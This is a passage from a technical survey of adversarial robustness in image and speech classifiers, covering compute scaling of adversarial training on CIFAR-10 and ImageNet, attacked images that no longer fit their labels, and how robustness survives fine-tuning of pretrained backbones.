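A developer with ten times the computation should use about three times the parameters and a little over three times the images. If the images are poor, more of the extra computation should go to a larger network. For the worst generator, a simpler method that uses only the best run at each budget gives exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images.

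The formula and two alternative versions all implied that the previous CIFAR-10 record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. That network, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), has 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Another of their networks matched the old record with 20% fewer FLOPs, and one trained entirely on synthetic images reached 71.7%. The network that reached 73.71% used more computation as well as allocating it better, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%.

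A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, since training on more images makes up for having fewer parameters. Anyone who plans to run or adapt the network many times would probably accept the extra training to get a smaller network.

### The plateau near 90%

If both N and D grow without limit, only the floor remains. With perfect synthetic images (an FID of zero), the floor is 0.48 and accuracy levels off at 90%. With the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues had, the floor is 0.56 and accuracy levels off at about 84%. On this account, flaws in the synthetic images lower the accuracy limit by about six points, and more computation cannot make up the difference.

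Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation in their record run, and would take 25,000 high-end 2024 GPUs about 3,000 years. The published constants, which are rounded, give an accuracy of 88.7% with that much computation, so 10³⁰ marks the region where the curve has almost flattened rather than the exact point where it reaches human accuracy.

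This extrapolation is uncertain because the plateau lies 16 points above the best accuracy observed and because the prediction depends on the formula fitted. For the same high-quality generator at 10²⁵ FLOPs, the three fitting methods predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. Bartoldson and colleagues treat these as broadly similar, but the line above converts them to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The 88% figure comes from a plain power law, which has no built-in floor on the loss, so the existence of a floor is partly an assumption about the shape of the curve.

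### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by testing whether people could classify the attacked images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified all 2,629 altered images, with a confidence rating for each answer. The three people also classified the originals.

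People's accuracy was about 25% lower on average on the altered images than on the originals. If we assume they would have correctly classified every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set is 90.46%. GPT-4's is 85.31%. The human figure is very close to the formula's plateau, which is the main reason to think the plateau is more than an artefact of curve fitting.

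Bartoldson and colleagues count 727 attacked images as invalid, about 7% of the test set. They treat an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers chose the correct label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The common summary that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label relies on a less strict measure, the average human error of 9.54%. Some of that error is unrelated to the attack, because the same people also misclassified some of the blurry originals.

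They describe two kinds of invalid image. In an ambiguous image, the attack has distorted the object until it is unrecognisable. In a deceptive image, the attack has made the object look like a different one, such as a cat with the outline of a bird, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Deceptive images make up 39% of the invalid ones. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely produce such images. A robust network ignores faint noise, so an attacker has to change features that people also use.

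On CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 8/255 is large enough to change the correct label of several images in every hundred. A network that classified these images "correctly" would be giving answers that most people would dispute. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%. The network is still 17 points below the human estimate, so invalid images explain the ceiling on robust accuracy but not most of the network's shortfall from it.

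The study had only three human participants, who knew the dataset and the purpose of the work. AutoAttack also altered the images to fool one particular network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them. Attacks on a stronger network would probably change the images differently, and might make a larger share of them invalid. The training attack can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after ten PGD steps, so during adversarial training the network is sometimes trained on a label that no longer fits the image.

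### AdvXL: a billion parameters and a billion images

The ImageNet evidence suggests the opposite. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web photographs. Before this, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet networks had about 200 million parameters, and most had been trained on only ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

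Their method, AdvXL, reduces computation by splitting training into two stages. The network first trains for a long time on small pictures against a weak attack, by default PGD-1, and then briefly on full-sized pictures against PGD-3. The network is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches, so shrinking a picture from 224 to 112 pixels on a side cuts it to about a quarter. The largest run used PGD-2 in the first stage, with 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels, followed by 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336.

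Photographs from the web come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the frozen text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, to turn each caption into a vector. The loss is low when a picture's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. The attack perturbs the picture to raise this loss, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary adversarial training.

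Wang and colleagues tested the design on a smaller ViT trained on ImageNet alone. They compared several ways to reduce the number of patches in the first stage, keeping the second stage the same. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 at a budget of 4/255.

| First stage | Computation relative to full-sized pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sized pictures, 224 pixels | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
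| Pictures shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Pictures shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Pictures shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One large block of patches, a quarter of the picture | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| A random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking images works better than masking them with the same amount of computation, presumably because a small picture still shows the whole object. Shrinking to the default of 112 pixels still lowers robust accuracy by two points compared with full-size images, but the first stage needs only a quarter of the computation.

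Using a weak attack in the first stage does not measurably reduce final robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with PGD-1, PGD-2 and PGD-3. The attack in the second stage matters more. Using PGD-3 there instead of PGD-1 raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by two points. Adding the second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5% and took about 60% more computation. Wang and colleagues report that using the same extra computation for a longer first stage worked significantly worse. Since the model reached 39.3% without the second stage, single-step training had not collapsed into catastrophic overfitting.

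### The AdvXL result and its price

The largest AdvXL network reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best network, Swin-L. Clean accuracy also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%. Although the AdvXL network was trained only against l-infinity attacks, its robust accuracy was 70.4% against l2 attacks and 46.7% against l1 attacks, about 13 to 14 points above the best earlier networks trained in the same way.

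| Network | Training data | Computation (10¹⁹ FLOPs, as published) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | ImageNet | 1.8, plus ordinary pre-training | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | ImageNet and 1.3 billion web images | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | ImageNet and 1.3 billion web images | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

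The largest run took 12 times the computation of the Swin-L run. Going from ViT-H to ViT-g took 60% more computation but raised robust accuracy by only 1.2 points and did not improve clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the plain method, with full-sized pictures and strong attacks throughout, would have needed about 20 times as much computation as AdvXL, or about 250 times as much as Swin-L. The estimate depends on the size of a full-sized picture. The network uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a picture has 36 patches at 84 pixels, 256 at 224 and 576 at 336. Replacing PGD-2 with PGD-3 adds about a third to the computation. Together, the larger pictures and stronger attack multiply the computation by about 20 if every picture is 336 pixels wide, but by only about nine at 224 pixels, the size earlier record holders trained on. Nobody has trained a model with the plain method at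 this scale, so its robust accuracy is also unknown. Judging by the small-scale tests, it might have been a couple of points higher than AdvXL's.

The published totals also leave out backward passes, since they match a count of K + 1 forward passes per sample. This hardly affects the ratio of 12, because both runs used similar attacks, but it does affect comparison with CIFAR-10. Including backward passes, and counting multiplications and additions separately as Bartoldson and colleagues do, brings the largest AdvXL run to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The CIFAR-10 record took about 1.4 × 10²¹. The two most robust classifiers therefore needed similar amounts of computation, although the AdvXL model sorts larger images into a thousand classes rather than ten.

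### Whether the two sets of results conflict

More computation appears to improve robustness more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Robustness rose 11.4 points on ImageNet with twelve times the computation, while Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 with ten times the computation. Wang and colleagues also trained a series of intermediate networks, which make it possible to separate the effect of computation from that of data.

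| Change | Increase in computation | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Debenedetti and colleagues' fit, from 60% | 10 times | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, from 73.7% | 10 times | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet data only, ViT-B to ViT-H | 11 times | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet data only, ViT-L to ViT-H | 3.4 times | 0.2 points |
| ViT-L, ImageNet to the larger ImageNet-21K, same number of samples | None | 1.4 points |
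| ViT-L, ImageNet to 400 million web images, longer training | 5 times | 7.5 points |
| ViT-H, ImageNet to 1.3 billion web images, longer training | 7 times | 13.3 points |

With the dataset held fixed, more computation improved robustness about as little on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so the two sets of results agree more than the papers' titles suggest. AdvXL's large gains came from adding varied new photographs together with the computation to train on them. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and add that longer training on ImageNet alone brought diminishing gains.

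CIFAR-10 research has had no such supply. Bartoldson and colleagues' record run used 300 million distinct synthetic images, but the models that generated them were trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Such images can fill in the space between known examples, but they are unlikely to include an unfamiliar kind of aeroplane. Adding outside images had a large effect. On the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, the version of a 2020 network, WideResNet-70-16, trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the version trained with additional images has 65.87%.

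Other differences between the datasets also favour ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is twice as large, and the pictures are 32 pixels across instead of 224 or more. Both make it easier for an attacker to redraw the object, so invalid images probably impose a lower ceiling on CIFAR-10. It is still unknown how many ImageNet pictures become invalid at 4/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small perturbations misled people on high-resolution pictures too.

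Starting levels also differ, but they explain less of the gap. The ImageNet network started at 59.6%, so it had more errors to remove than the CIFAR-10 network at 73.7%. AdvXL removed 28% of the remaining errors with 12 times the computation, while the CIFAR-10 formula predicts a 9% reduction for ten times, so the gap is smaller by this measure but still there. A more useful difference is how much accuracy on unaltered pictures (clean accuracy) could still improve, because robust accuracy cannot exceed it. Clean accuracy rose by five points along with robust accuracy on ImageNet, but it was already above 93% on CIFAR-10.

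These results don't establish a scaling law for ImageNet. Wang and colleagues report eight configurations in their scaling series, each run once, and several steps change the network, the data and the length of training together. They saw no sign of saturation, but Bartoldson and colleagues' curve would also show none over a short range. A proper test would vary computation and the diversity of the data separately, on the same task, and include a floor in the fitted curve.

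### What a computation axis leaves out

The architecture and the training recipe can matter as much as a large increase in computation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. They also replaced the first layer of each, which cuts the picture into patches in one step, with a convolutional stem, a short stack of small convolutions. The ImageNet results below, all at 4/255, come from Croce and colleagues' leaderboard and include ResNet-50, an older network about the size of ConvNeXt-T, for comparison.

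| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 72.56% | 48.08% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem | 74.10% | 52.42% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 77.00% | 57.70% |

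Robust accuracy rises by 14.5 points from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T, which is almost the same size, and by another 8.2 points from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-L, which has about seven times as many parameters. The architecture doesn't account for all of the first gain, because Singh and colleagues also started from ordinary pre-trained weights and used a newer training recipe. A ViT-B from a different group in 2022 reached only 34.40%, twenty points below Singh and colleagues' ViT-B. Using larger test images also raised the robust accuracy of their ConvNeXt-L, from 57.7% at 224 pixels wide to 59.4% at 320, with no further training.

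Rankings of architectures also depend on scale. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet alone, a base-sized ConvNeXt beat a base-sized ViT, 54.2% to 52.5%. With 400 million web images and larger networks, the ViT won, 62.2% to 58.5%. So a developer who picks an architecture based on small runs might pick the wrong one for a large shared model.

Some studies use the word "robustness" for a different quantity, so their scaling results are not comparable with the others. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, nearly all ordinary. They found that ten times the training data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2 points, and ten times the parameters lowered it by 13.4. Their attacks include geometric masks over the picture, added objects, noise and changes of artistic style. These have no perturbation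 budget and do not use the target network's gradients. A model can do well against them without being robust in the sense used here. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 0.00% on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard. The effects of data and parameters are also hard to separate, because the models trained on more data tended to be larger.

### The records as of 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% in 2024. Their result is first on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* noted that the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024.

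*VanillaBench* ranks *MeanSparse* (2024) first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, but the leaderboard's own table lists that network at 73.10%. *MeanSparse* blocks small variations in the internal features of a network that has already been adversarially trained, so its gain would not come from extra training computation. The lower figure may come from a stronger attack than AutoAttack. Results vary less across attacks for networks that rely on adversarial training alone. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran 17 attacks in sequence on several CIFAR-10 networks. Three conventional networks scored 0.10 to 0.16 points lower than under AutoAttack, while one that mixes a robust and an ordinary classifier scored 0.99 points lower.

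On ImageNet, the leaderboard's top result is about eleven points below the best published one. Its top entry is a Swin-L network with 59.68%, and *VanillaBench* again reports a higher figure for a *MeanSparse* network, 62.12%. The leaderboard does not include AdvXL's 71.0%, from 2024.

Even the best robust networks are less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture and finds that the robust networks are, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard average 77.9% clean accuracy, 13 points below the best ordinary model. AdvXL cuts that gap to about seven points, but the comparison is loose because the ordinary model had a different architecture and different training data.

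*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, for language models trained to detect spam, the computation needed to limit attacks to a 10% success rate grew more slowly than model size.

The robust image classifiers that took the most computation to train are already public. Developers can download the two largest AdvXL networks, from UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), from its code repository under a permissive licence, so they can start from 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet without repeating the training run.

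## Reusing a robust model with ordinary fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning runs no attacks on the downstream task, and its loss does not reward robustness, so any robustness in the new classifier has to come from the backbone.

### Why robustness can carry over

A linear classifier on a frozen backbone gives each class j a score, w_j · g(x) + b_j, where g(x) is the feature vector of the image, w_j is the weight vector of the class and b_j is a constant. It then picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it picks class y, and call the difference between the scores of y and a rival class j the margin, m_j. Suppose also that no permitted perturbation can move the feature vector by more than a distance r. The attack can change the margin only through the product of w_y − w_j and the movement of the features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that product is never larger than r times the norm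 of w_y − w_j. The answer therefore stays the same if

$$m_j > r\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2 \quad \text{for every } j \neq y.$$

If the margin is 3, the weight norm is 4 and r is 0.5, the attack can reduce the margin by at most 2, so class y still scores higher. If r is 5, the attack could reduce the margin by as much as 20, so that result is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee holds for r below 0.75, the distance from the feature vector to the boundary between the two classes. Beyond that distance the attack may still fail, because the features may move along the boundary instead of towards it.

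Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove this condition, along with a bound on the loss that needs no particular downstream task. For a given set of images, the bound is

$$\text{average rise in loss under attack} \;\le\; C\,L(W)\times \text{average of } \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2.$$

C limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and L(W) measures the size of the classifier's weights. The last factor, called the adversarial sensitivity score, is the largest feature movement on each image, averaged over all images. Computing it requires images but no labels, so a developer can check a backbone on a new kind of image before training anything.

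Both results are loose in practice. Nern and colleagues took a backbone adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier was correct under attack on 42.2% of test images, but only 13.4% of images met the margin condition, all of which survived the attack. The measured rise in loss, divided by C and L(W), was 0.08, against a bound of 0.98. They also used an attack to measure how far the features move. That attack may miss the worst perturbation, so an image that meets the condition is very likely safe, but not provably safe.

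The value of r depends on the images as well as the backbone. For a robust ImageNet backbone, the sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, which contains photographs of scenery and buildings. It was 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. With linear probing, robust accuracy was 85.3% on Intel Image, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST, although clean accuracy was at least 87% on all three. The backbone had learned stable features only for images like those it trained on, and enlarging a 32-pixel picture to ImageNet size produces a blurry image unlike them.

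### Freezing the backbone

*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reported the first detailed tests of this kind of reuse. The researchers, several of whom had also worked on Free adversarial training, first tested which part of a network makes it robust. They split robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random values and retrained those on unaltered images from the same dataset. Retraining only the last few blocks slightly raised accuracy under PGD-20, but robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the features.

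They then froze the backbone and trained a new final layer for a different dataset. The table compares the result with adversarial training from scratch on the target dataset. All robust accuracies were measured against the PGD-20 attack.

| Source and target | Budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary source | Clean accuracy, robust source | Robust accuracy, robust source | Robust accuracy, adversarial training on target |
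|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.1% | 72.1% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.7% | 41.6% | 11.6% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.5% | 88.3% | 22.7% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.8% | 68.9% | 15.2% | 29.5% |

With an ordinary source model, robust accuracy was never above 0.05%, so robustness transfers from a robust source. But the frozen robust features reached only about 40% to 50% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the target. Freezing also limits clean accuracy, because a linear classifier can use only the information already in the features. A backbone trained on one set of classes may have discarded details that matter for another, and a robust backbone has discarded more, since it can't rely on details that a small perturbation could erase. The ImageNet backbone lost less clean accuracy than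 the CIFAR ones, probably because it was trained on a much wider range of images.

In another test, Shafahi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes, trained a robust network on one half, and adapted it to each half. Averaged over the two, clean accuracy was 61.7% and robust accuracy 20.5%, compared with 59.9% and 22.8% for adversarial training on the whole dataset. The comparison favors the adapted networks, which they present as matching adversarial training, because choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100, and half of the average comes from classes the backbone had already learned. Robust accuracy was 15.9% on the unfamiliar half and 25.2% on the familiar one.

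Frozen features have a clearer advantage when labelled images are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class. With very few images, the frozen ImageNet backbone had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch or adversarial fine-tuning of the same backbone. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust but took about three times the computation.

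They also found that PGD-20 can overstate robustness. When they put five extra layers on top of an ordinary, non-robust ImageNet backbone, accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-100 rose from 0% to 6.6%. The extra layers let the network fit its training data perfectly, and its high confidence left PGD with almost no gradient to follow. The CW attack, which uses a different loss, brought accuracy back to 0.00%. Classifiers built on a robust backbone stayed robust under CW, so their robustness was not just a result of PGD lacking a gradient.

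### Updating the backbone on clean data

A developer who wants higher clean accuracy can fine-tune the backbone too, but this can make the model less robust. Features that an attacker can easily change are often useful for classifying unaltered images. Robust pre-training suppressed those features, but clean fine-tuning brings them back whenever they reduce the loss. Small increases in each layer's sensitivity also multiply through the network. If each of ten layers amplifies a disturbance by 10% more than before, the whole network amplifies it by up to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as much.

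Nern and colleagues measured both the feature movement and the accuracy before and after full fine-tuning on clean data:

| Robust backbone and task | Linear probing, clean / robust | Full fine-tuning, clean / robust | Sensitivity score, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 0.98, 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 1.05, 6.86 |
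| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% | 2.11, 6.68 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 15.7, 12.6 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 53.2, 9.0 |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 2.7, 3.8 |

In the first row, clean accuracy rose by 23 points, but the features became nine times as easy to move and almost all the robustness disappeared. With the ImageNet backbone, the same procedure improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The frozen features were already unstable on those enlarged images, so they had little robustness to lose, and training on the images made them more stable. Training the final layer first and then the whole network raised robust accuracy further, to 44.5% on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% on Fashion-MNIST.

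The attack on the ImageNet backbone appears to have been mild, since it raised the average loss on ImageNet only from 1.38 to 1.64. A stronger attack might shrink the gains in the lower half of the table. Even so, whether to update a robust backbone on clean data should depend on its sensitivity score on the new images. A low score is a reason to freeze the backbone, while a high score is a reason to try something else.

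Shafahi and colleagues tried to get the accuracy of fine-tuning without the damage by penalising the network for forgetting. Their loss adds a second term to the ordinary one:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\|g_\theta(x)-g_0(x)\|_2,$$

where g₀ is the original robust backbone and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program computes g₀(x) once for every training image and stores it, so the penalty takes little extra computation. The drawback is that training can't use randomly cropped or flipped images, whose features would be different. On the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, λ traded one kind of accuracy for the other:

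| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuning, λ = 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.1% | 17.7% |

At λ = 0.005, the network gained seven points of clean accuracy over the frozen backbone and lost almost no robustness. The penalty compares features only on unaltered images, so it limits the effect of an attack indirectly, by keeping the backbone close to the original. The penalty can't add robustness that the original lacked, and the best result is 27 points below adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

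### Retraining only the later layers

A developer can also freeze the early layers and retrain only the later ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, transferred a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 this way and tested it against PGD-100 attacks at 8/255. Clean accuracy rose with every additional block they retrained. Robust accuracy rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly and so had more correct predictions that could survive an attack, but fell nearly to zero as they retrained more blocks.

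Their method, CARTL, acts on both parts of the network. During robust pre-training, it adds a penalty on the distance between the features of an unaltered image and those of its attacked version, measured at the last layer that will later stay frozen. This reduces r directly. During clean fine-tuning, it limits how much the retrained layers can amplify the movement that remains. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector, and multiplies the result by a constant no greater than 1. Chen and colleagues tested the second part, non-expansive fine-tuning, on its own as well:

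| Blocks retrained | Plain fine-tuning, clean / robust | Non-expansive fine-tuning only, clean / robust | Both parts of CARTL, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.2% / 25.2% | 83.7% / 26.3% | 85.5% / 28.5% |
| 6 | 86.9% / 25.4% | 86.9% / 28.0% | 87.8% / 30.9% |
| 8 | 90.8% / 18.5% | 90.9% / 30.0% | 91.3% / 29.3% |

Chen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 28 points, but that figure compares CARTL with the forgetting penalty at about 90% clean accuracy, where the penalty leaves almost no robustness. Compared with plain fine-tuning, CARTL gains 3 to 11 points. On other transfers, it raised robust accuracy from 30.3% to 47.3% (CIFAR-100 to a set of German traffic signs) and from 11.5% to 21.7% (CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers).

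The pre-training penalty requires a model's makers to decide in advance how many layers later users will retrain, which is awkward for a model that many people will reuse. Non-expansive fine-tuning has no such requirement, and with eight retrained blocks it did as well without the penalty as with it. Freezing the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages from the training data, is even simpler and provides part of the benefit. The plain baseline in the table already does this. With eight blocks retrained, updating those layers instead lowered robust accuracy from 18.5% to 14.4% and raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points.

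Chen and colleagues compare CARTL only with other forms of clean fine-tuning. Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 that reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 at the same perturbation budget, so the gap between CARTL and adversarial training is probably around 15 points. PGD-100 is a thorough attack, but it uses only one loss and was not designed specifically to break CARTL.

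### Contrastive pre-training, and what AutoAttack changes

Contrastive learning trains a backbone without labels to produce similar features for different versions of the same picture, such as two random crops, and different features for different pictures. Adding an attacked copy as another version penalises feature movement under attack, which is what matters for a linear classifier. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* that earlier attempts at this lost much of their robustness under linear probing, and proposed a version called AdvCL.

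AdvCL uses four versions of each picture: two random transformations, an attacked copy of the original and a copy that keeps only its fine detail. Earlier methods attacked the randomly transformed copies, although a real attacker would alter the whole picture. Most of the gain comes from attacking the original, which raises accuracy under PGD-20 from about 42% to 50%. AdvCL also clusters the training pictures by their features in another network and trains adversarially to predict each picture's cluster, which brings the features closer to what a classifier needs. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the clusters lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.5% to 48.9%.

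Fan and colleagues tested ResNet-18 backbones, pre-trained and linearly probed on CIFAR-10, against PGD-20 and the stronger AutoAttack, both at 8/255. Under PGD-20, the contrastive method AdvCL had 50.5% accuracy, six points more than ordinary supervised adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its lead shrank to 0.4 points, with 42.6% against 42.2%. RoCL, an older contrastive method, fell from 39.5% under PGD-20 to 28.4% under AutoAttack. The PGD figures for frozen features and CARTL may therefore be too high as well.

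Fan and colleagues also measured how much worse linear probing performs than adversarial full fine-tuning from the same starting point. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Pre-training | Pre-training and target data | Linear probing, AutoAttack | Adversarial fine-tuning, AutoAttack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 46.2% | 4.0 points |
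| AdvCL | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 | 42.6% | 49.8% | 7.2 points |
| Supervised | CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 22.3% | 33.1% | 10.8 points |
| AdvCL | CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 25.7% | 34.7% | 9.0 points |
| Supervised | CIFAR-100, STL-10 | 19.5% | 29.2% | 9.6 points |
| AdvCL | CIFAR-100, STL-10 | 20.9% | 30.5% | 9.7 points |

The drop in robust accuracy is smaller when pre-training and the downstream task use the same images, but this hardly counts as reusing a model. On a new dataset, linear probing lost nine to eleven points, between a quarter and a third of the robust accuracy. Fan and colleagues left out clean fine-tuning of the whole network because they thought it could not preserve robustness.

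### Better clean accuracy is a different claim

Some papers report that robust models "transfer better" in the sense of higher accuracy on unaltered images after fine-tuning. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) trained one ordinary and three robust ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and adapted them to six datasets. The study varied the number of retrained blocks, the number of training images and the random seed, producing 14,400 fine-tuned models. The best robust network, trained with an l2 budget of 3, was more accurate than the ordinary one on all six datasets. It also learned faster, and its advantage was largest when training images were scarce or the new images looked least like ImageNet.

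Utrera and colleagues explain this by saying that adversarial training makes a network rely less on textures and more on shapes, which remain useful across more kinds of picture. On a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced, the robust network reached 64.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary one. They say that a later paper by Salman and colleagues, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), reaches broadly the same conclusion through different experiments, including some with frozen features and some with networks of different widths.

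This appears to contradict Shafahi and colleagues, whose robust ImageNet backbone gave lower clean accuracy than an ordinary one. Two differences in set-up could explain the disagreement. Shafahi and colleagues used an l-infinity budget of 5/255, which Utrera and colleagues' results suggest is worse for transfer than an l2 budget of 3. They also retrained only the final layer, whereas Utrera and colleagues got their best results by retraining one to three blocks. A developer who doesn't care about attacks may therefore still have a good reason to start from a robust model. But a gain in clean accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that any robustness survived, and retraining the blocks that produce the gain may remove the robustness.

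### Stabilising every layer of a speech model

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) tests clean adaptation on three widely used speech backbones, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM. Downstream speech tasks usually keep the backbone frozen and train a linear classifier on a learned weighted average of the features from all its layers. Nobody knows in advance which layers a future task will rely on most, so stabilising only the last one, as in robust CLIP image encoders, leaves the others vulnerable to attack.

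The first stage therefore fine-tunes the ordinary backbone on 100 hours of unlabelled speech to minimise how far an attack moves the features in the worst-affected layer. A weighted average of the layers' movements can't be larger than the largest of them, so limiting the worst layer's movement also limits the movement of any weighted average of layers that a later task uses. A second term keeps the features of unaltered speech close to their original values. Without this term, feature movement fell by 93%, but robust accuracy was 30 points lower than with it, because the backbone had become stable partly by discarding information that the tasks needed.

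The second stage begins after the task's mixture and classifier have been trained on clean data. It freezes everything except the classifier, which it trains to increase the distance between each training example and the nearest class boundary. The objective measures this distance rather than the margin between class scores, because multiplying all the classifier's weights by ten would raise that margin without moving any boundary. Neither this stage nor the clean training before it uses adversarial examples.

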